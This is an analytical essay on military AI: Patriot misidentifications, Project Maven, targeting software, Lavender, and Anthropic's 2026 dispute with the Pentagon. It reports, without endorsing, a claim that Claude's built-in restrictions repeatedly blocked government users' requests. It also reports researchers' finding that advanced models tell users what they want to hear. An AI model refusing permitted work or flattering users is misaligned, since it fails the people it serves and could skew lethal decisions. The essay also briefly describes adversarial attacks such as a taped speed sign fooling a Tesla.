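Hawley doubts that crews can reliably identify and discard false alarms under supervisory control, in which a machine acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of the Army's air defence branch, described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

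Few people can stay alert for long while watching a screen where nothing unusual happens. If the system keeps being right, they stop checking it. They also get less practice doing the task themselves, so they are slower to notice a problem and take over. Automation therefore tends to require more training, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army trained Patriot crews less and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley had warned about all this in an unpublished 1992 paper. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

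Vane initially worried about the soldiers' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", as quoted in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Army called its study the Patriot Vigilance Project, but the researchers warned against blaming operators too much.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software. They left most testing by soldiers until late, when changing the design was expensive. Hawley recalled that an insect could change the settings on an early set of controls by landing on it, and that the Army fielded the controls because it had already spent the money. This history, little of which appears in Atherton's essay, weakens any explanation based on inattentive crews, because even an alert operator would have had a minute to decide and the wrong symbol on the screen.

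### Training data and the battlefield

Atherton uses the Patriot's difficulties to illustrate how hard it is to get accurate training data. That is a stretch, because the Tornado met criteria that engineers had programmed into the computer, whereas newer systems learn to recognise targets from large sets of examples. With both kinds, people design a system for one set of conditions and then use it in another. The older kind is easier to correct. Investigators could examine the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a learned model may have no comparable rule to examine.

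Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, wrote about the newer kind in *Known Unknowns* (2021). He argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the sample of data developers use to build and test a system, and that an enemy will also try to make the system fail.

Atherton had covered the report when it came out, in the Popular Science article *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. He described a sales demonstration of software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. In another case, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85.

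He also explained that soldiers can watch for an error that testers have already found, such as a camera confusing trees with people. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people and this never came up in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

Holland Michel told UNIDIR, his institute, that the ways autonomous systems fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". In the Patriot's case, the Army deserves more blame than "unforeseeable" implies. Testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and training exercises had shown that its friend-or-foe system worked poorly, but nobody had fixed either problem.

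### What the remedies cost

By the time of Atherton's essay, Army rules allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. Crews still typically used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. Manual mode is slower, which could be fatal if many threats arrive together. The rule also depends on the computer's classification of the target, a gap that Atherton comes close to pointing out. In 2003 the computer classified both aircraft as missiles, so the rule would not have protected either of them.

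After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed a stricter rule that barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down after the rule took effect.

Lewis proposes letting the machine bear more of the risk. An uncrewed vehicle can wait, or move closer for a better look, where a frightened soldier might shoot. He cites checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American troops with little time to react fired on civilians they believed were attackers. His approach would mean losing some machines and perhaps failing some missions. That makes sense for a scouting robot, but much less for a Patriot battery, which has soldiers inside and others depending on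 it. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the battery's crew if the track had been a real missile.

Atherton also recommends adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. This takes time and money, and testers find only the failures they think to look for. The Patriot also shows that finding a fault is not enough if nobody has the power to hold back the weapon until it is fixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposed certifying military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract, on the grounds that brittleness and opacity are design problems. The Pentagon has been pushing for speed instead. War on the Rocks described a memo that required the department to deploy new models within a month. The memo also called for reliable and controllable AI, but assigned no office or funding to ensure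 this.

The last remedy is traceability, one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. It means that the relevant staff have "an appropriate understanding of the technology" and can audit its data and methods. To help with this, the Pentagon's AI centre gave 79 companies contracts worth up to $15 million each for testing and evaluation technology, according to Atherton. The other four principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee, drafted all five, and WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) credits the researcher Heather Roff with writing them.

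The expense may be the smaller problem. If the Pentagon applied the principle strictly, it might have to give up some deep-learning models that perform well but that nobody can fully explain. Applying it loosely would produce records that help an investigator months later, but not a crew with one minute to decide.

### Would robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Atherton had given the opposing case in his 2018 New York Times article, *Are Killer Robots the Future of War?* Tony Cerri, who had overseen data science and simulations at the Army's training command, asked readers to imagine fighting in a city against an enemy who uses civilians as shields. He said a soldier can't deal with every situation and will eventually make a mistake, while a robot "operating with milliseconds" could analyse far more data and choose the right moment and weapon to limit harm to civilians.

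Atherton replied that this ignores the unforeseen behaviour of machines that interpret the world differently from people. His examples were a Tesla on autopilot that drove under a lorry in 2016, killing the car's owner, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

The examples show that machines make strange mistakes, but not that they make more mistakes than people. A self-driving car could fail in ways no human driver would and still kill fewer people per mile. Cerri had no figures either. Atherton's point is stronger if every copy of a weapon runs the same software, because one unforeseen error could then recur wherever an army uses the weapon, while a tired soldier's mistake is usually confined to one place.

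Lewis offers a better argument for machines than Cerri does. Cerri valued their speed, but speed contributed to the Tornado's loss. An uncrewed machine's advantage may be that it can act slowly, since nobody dies if it waits too long to defend itself.

To settle the question, researchers would need to test soldiers, machines, and soldiers using machines in the same situations, and count both wrongful attacks and missed threats. The tests should differ from the training data, include an opponent trying to deceive both soldiers and machines, and have a realistic mix of targets. A classifier could score well in a test where half the objects are missiles, but most of its missile identifications could still be wrong in a sky like Iraq's, where missiles were rare. It would also help to record the source of each error. Carol Kuntz, in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, traces AI errors to the training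 data, the algorithm, or the user's interpretation of the result.

The public would need to know both how often weapons already in service work and how often they fail. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* criticizes the lack of even basic public information about the safety and effectiveness of the Pentagon's systems. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that military units appoint officers to document AI flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report other mishaps.

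Misidentification is clearly still a problem, but recent accidents can't show whether more automation would have made it better or worse. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, also mentions three F-15s lost to friendly fire earlier in the war with Iran and a Navy F/A-18 that the Navy itself shot down in December 2024.

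### Mistakes that nobody notices

By 2026 Atherton worried less about any particular weapon than about how automation makes mistakes hard to see. "Automation makes what it automates opaque and then invisible," he said in The Foreign Service Journal's *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy*. People don't notice errors in the process while the product seems to work, and when an accident happens they may not know that there was an error or how it arose. He wanted red-teaming and tools for forensic investigation. He also expected the Pentagon's AI to repeat known faults of civilian tools, such as racial bias.

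Atherton was more positive about uses in which a person can review the result. The most compelling military AI he had seen before leaving the beat was "profoundly boring" software that predicts where ships are rusting. He also advised offices to look at how they do a job before adopting an AI tool, then check what has changed three to six months later. His argument with Cerri lacked this kind of before-and-after comparison.

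The Patriot cases only partly fit his view, because these mistakes became known quickly. The victims were allied aircrew, and the British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witnesses from both countries. If a machine mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle, there may be no inquiry, and its operators may record the strike as a success.

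## Software that helps choose targets, from Project Maven to Claude

Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017, was a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses intelligence or proposes targets but, unlike the Patriot's computer, cannot fire a weapon. American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, wanted software to speed up the analysis in the campaign against ISIS.

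Maven's developers trained algorithms on labelled pictures to classify new objects by their resemblance to familiar ones. The algorithms then labelled objects such as vehicles and weapons in drone video. Analysts checked the labelled footage, and troops could use the results to pick targets. Teams of three had previously done all of this by eye. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, expected the software to help analysts get through two or three times as much video. He told a conference in July 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

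### The protest at Google

The Pentagon had hired Google to write the image-recognition software, but most of the company's staff learned of the contract only in early 2018. Thousands of them signed a petition against it, and nearly a dozen had resigned by May. Google told employees that it was "only" a $9 million project, but The Intercept reported that leaked messages showed executives hoped it could grow to $250 million a year. In June Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

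Atherton examined those principles that July in C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018). He thought only the ban on weapons was a firm refusal. The same software that finds people in drone video can warn a patrol about an ambush or help plan an attack on a camp when few guards are on duty. Google had also built its Maven software on TensorFlow, an open-source library, so the Pentagon could keep developing the algorithms without Google. Atherton expected the Pentagon to take the work to another company.

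In early 2019 a Google executive told staff that an unnamed company would take over Google's work on Project Maven and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google would therefore still supply computers for Maven, although it had stopped writing software for the project.

Atherton also suggested that the Pentagon might win over sceptical programmers by being more transparent. Open-source code lets outsiders look for flaws without seeing any secret footage. This was optimistic, because the code alone doesn't show how often the software is wrong on real footage or what officers do with its labels. Transparency also wouldn't have satisfied the Google employees, who objected in their letter to any help with military surveillance or "potentially lethal outcomes".

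### Palantir takes over, and Google returns

Project Maven's early software was poor. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project, described its first trials in Somalia to Hendrix (2026). The algorithm processed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also flagged everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The project sent someone to work alongside them and adjust it. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob could hide anything carried on the shoulder. Some sceptics changed their minds when the algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom the analysts had missed, but Manson said the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

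After the protest led Google to leave the project, Cukor turned to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one display. By April 2026 every US combatant command was using it. It is now a "program of record", which means it has long-term funding, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

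Google has since returned to military AI work. It dropped its public pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and in spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that about 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter against the deal. Under the contract, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards if they blocked a lawful government use.

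The employees had less leverage than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where people could organise. This time, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have left Google nearly alone. More money was also at stake. The Bulletin counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI companies' defence work in the last fiscal year.

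### Confidently wrong

The Pentagon was trying to buy such software before Maven. In January 2022 Atherton wrote *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, which drew on contract documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. They described VIGILANT, a programme the Air Force commissioned in 2016 from Kitware, a New York software company. The programme began with satellite images, and its sponsors suggested using it to map crop damage as well as monitor enemy forces. A second contract in 2018 added other sensors, including those on aircraft. The software would compare new images with old ones to detect changes, and might eventually follow one vehicle across a country to an insurgent network.

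Some targets are so rare that there are few pictures of them to train software on. Kitware's solution was to create synthetic data by building a 3D model of the object and inserting it into the training images. Atherton asked readers to imagine doing this for a chemical weapons plant. If the developers assume that such plants have storage tanks outside, the software may flag a harmless factory with tanks outside, and a strike on it would probably kill people. The error would come from the developers' assumption about enemy plants, even though the software had matched the image correctly.

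He also reported a test described by an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson. Developers had trained a target-recognition program on pictures of a missile from one angle. When the missile was shown from another angle, the program identified it correctly only 25% of the time, though its confidence score was about 90%. Such overconfidence is a worse problem than a high error rate alone, because a busy reviewer would use the confidence score to decide which results need a second look.

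Atherton was less persuasive about a 2020 update to the contract, which asked for models that Kitware could train in a matter of hours. He took this to mean that the Air Force trusted the process enough to rush it into combat, but the Air Force could still test a quickly trained model at length. He made a stronger point about a request that the software run on the aircraft or satellite itself. The contract still required a "user-in-the-loop", but if the machine sends back only its conclusions, the user can approve them but not check the images behind them.

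Liz O'Sullivan, who left the AI company Clarifai in 2019 over its work on Maven, told Atherton that the military might train a model on its own record of drone strikes and so repeat its old mistakes. The record may also be missing the worst mistakes. Atherton cited a New York Times investigation of Talon Anvil, an American unit that picked targets in Syria and Iraq and turned drone cameras away shortly before its strikes hit. Without video of those strikes, nobody can train software on the mistakes in them or investigate them properly.

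### Outside the Pentagon's autonomy policy

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and engage targets, but not software that only recommends them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that officials have given this software little attention because they presume it leaves human judgment intact. In their illustration, an analyst asks for targets and gets a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to attack it. When the target is about to move, the software suggests a new plan that uses a bomb with a larger blast radius. People make every decision, but the software determines which options they see and how risky each one looks.

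This makes the directive's boundary look odd. The policy covers a Harpy that finds a radar by itself, but not a program that proposes hundreds of people to attack, as long as somebody approves each strike. The reason for the difference is that a person can reject a recommendation. The value of that chance depends on how much time the person has and what else they can check.

Manson said that Central Command had reported striking a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, and more than 12,000 by early April 2026. She reported that the command used the Maven Smart System, with both image recognition and Anthropic's language model Claude. Central Command itself said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. Officers could have had more than 86 seconds for each target, because many teams work at once and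 planners may have prepared much of the first day's list in advance. Manson also cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason for the pace.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software. They want it to name one accountable person for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, require people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, and keep logs that an investigator could read later. Naming a person would take little effort and would be worth doing even if nothing else changed. Careful review would use up much of the time that the software saves, and the Pentagon buys the software to save time.

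### A permission structure

In his 2026 interview with The Foreign Service Journal, Atherton said that one of the long-feared dangers of military AI is that it works as a "permission structure", an arrangement that makes people feel entitled to do what they might otherwise hesitate to do. When software generates the targets and people act on them, he said, the decision becomes "possibly untraceable and likely unaccountable". He said the laws of war already account for bad orders and bad intelligence because humans are behind both.

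His example was Lavender, a program that Israel used in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians for assassination as suspected militants, most of them junior. That figure includes everyone the program marked, whether or not Israel attacked or killed them. According to the magazine's sources, people used to make these judgments, but with Lavender "AI did most of the work instead". The Israeli military denied that such a kill list existed.

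If the sources are right, Lavender is good evidence for half of Atherton's argument. The army had been limited in how many people it could target because building a case against each person was slow, and the program removed that limit. The other half, that nobody can be held responsible, does not follow. Commanders decided to use Lavender, and officers decided how much checking to require before a strike. A court could judge those decisions, as it could in the Zaporizhzhia case.

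The difficulty is more practical than legal. The people who built the program, the commander who adopted it and the officer who approved a name share responsibility, and each can say they reasonably relied on the others. Armies also keep the records secret. Neither problem is new, as Talon Anvil showed when it turned a camera away from a strike. AI adds a plausible excuse that an army can use thousands of times.

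### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The interview also covered the best-known argument about AI and the American military in 2026. Claude had been the first leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its maker, Anthropic, had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contract still barred two uses, which the company described in February as "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons".

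The Pentagon wanted no such exceptions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. Hegseth then declared it a supply-chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work. The label is normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

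In court the Pentagon gave practical reasons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. These are real problems for an army, which can't stop mid-operation to argue about a contract. Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for publicly opposing the two uses.

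Atherton thought Anthropic had drawn its line at least as much to protect its reputation and avoid blame for "undeniable war crimes" as for any other reason. He described the company as a defence contractor that hoped to outlast the administration without going to jail for helping it, and as "not necessarily a stalwart defender of human interests". He pointed out that it had been content with other lawful military work. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments and "target identification".

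He offered no direct evidence of the company's motives, and the terms fit only part of his explanation. A company mainly afraid of liability for war crimes would have worried about target identification, where a mistake by Claude could contribute to an unlawful strike, but Anthropic allowed that use. It refused surveillance of Americans, which is not a war crime. Concern for reputation fits better. When OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". But principle would also have led Anthropic to refuse, and it lost the Pentagon's business by doing so, so one can't tell from the outcome which motive mattered more.

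The motive matters less to Atherton's larger argument than what the contract left out. Claude could help produce a list of people to attack, and no fully autonomous weapon would be involved as long as a person approved each strike. Anthropic's two exceptions would not have prevented an American version of Lavender, and the Pentagon's preferred term, "any lawful use", would have prevented one only if a court found it unlawful.

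Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws, and the courts have split. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that one was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk, and held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly holds the government to limits on its product is not a supply-chain risk in the legal sense, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

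On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. They argued that the stated security risk was a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing a formal justification (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

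The ruling may come too late to affect Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the Maven Smart System had moved off Claude months earlier and that about 90% of all classified work had followed. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), he said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. The change of supplier doesn't affect who is responsible for the targets that the software proposes.

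### Is it only word association?

Atherton told the Foreign Service Journal that much of what language models do with text is "simple word association", unlike the way a diplomat would process and summarise it. He described Claude as a black box that matches patterns until its results impress people.

This description has some basis in how developers build the models, which first learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. But it was out of date by late 2026 as an account of what the models can do. By then they were proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, sometimes in a form that software could check, and completing programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A long proof fails if one step is wrong, so a system that only combined words that often occur together would almost never produce a valid one.

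His practical warning, that the models' authoritative tone may lead diplomats and attachés to believe they have more accurate information than they do, holds up better. No tool can check whether a man in an intercepted phone call is a militant the way software can check a proof. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list faults that researchers have observed in experiments with the most advanced models, including a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A targeting system with that fault could underestimate civilian deaths because the officer using it plainly wants to go ahead.

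Atherton's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on his description of language models. A program like Lavender can mark somebody as a suspect without one, and the early Maven only recognised objects in pictures. If anything, better models make it harder to decide who is responsible. A commander who orders a strike based on the output of a program known to be unreliable is plainly to blame for the result. But when the program has been right for months, relying on it looks reasonable, so an officer who then approves a single wrong name seems less to blame.
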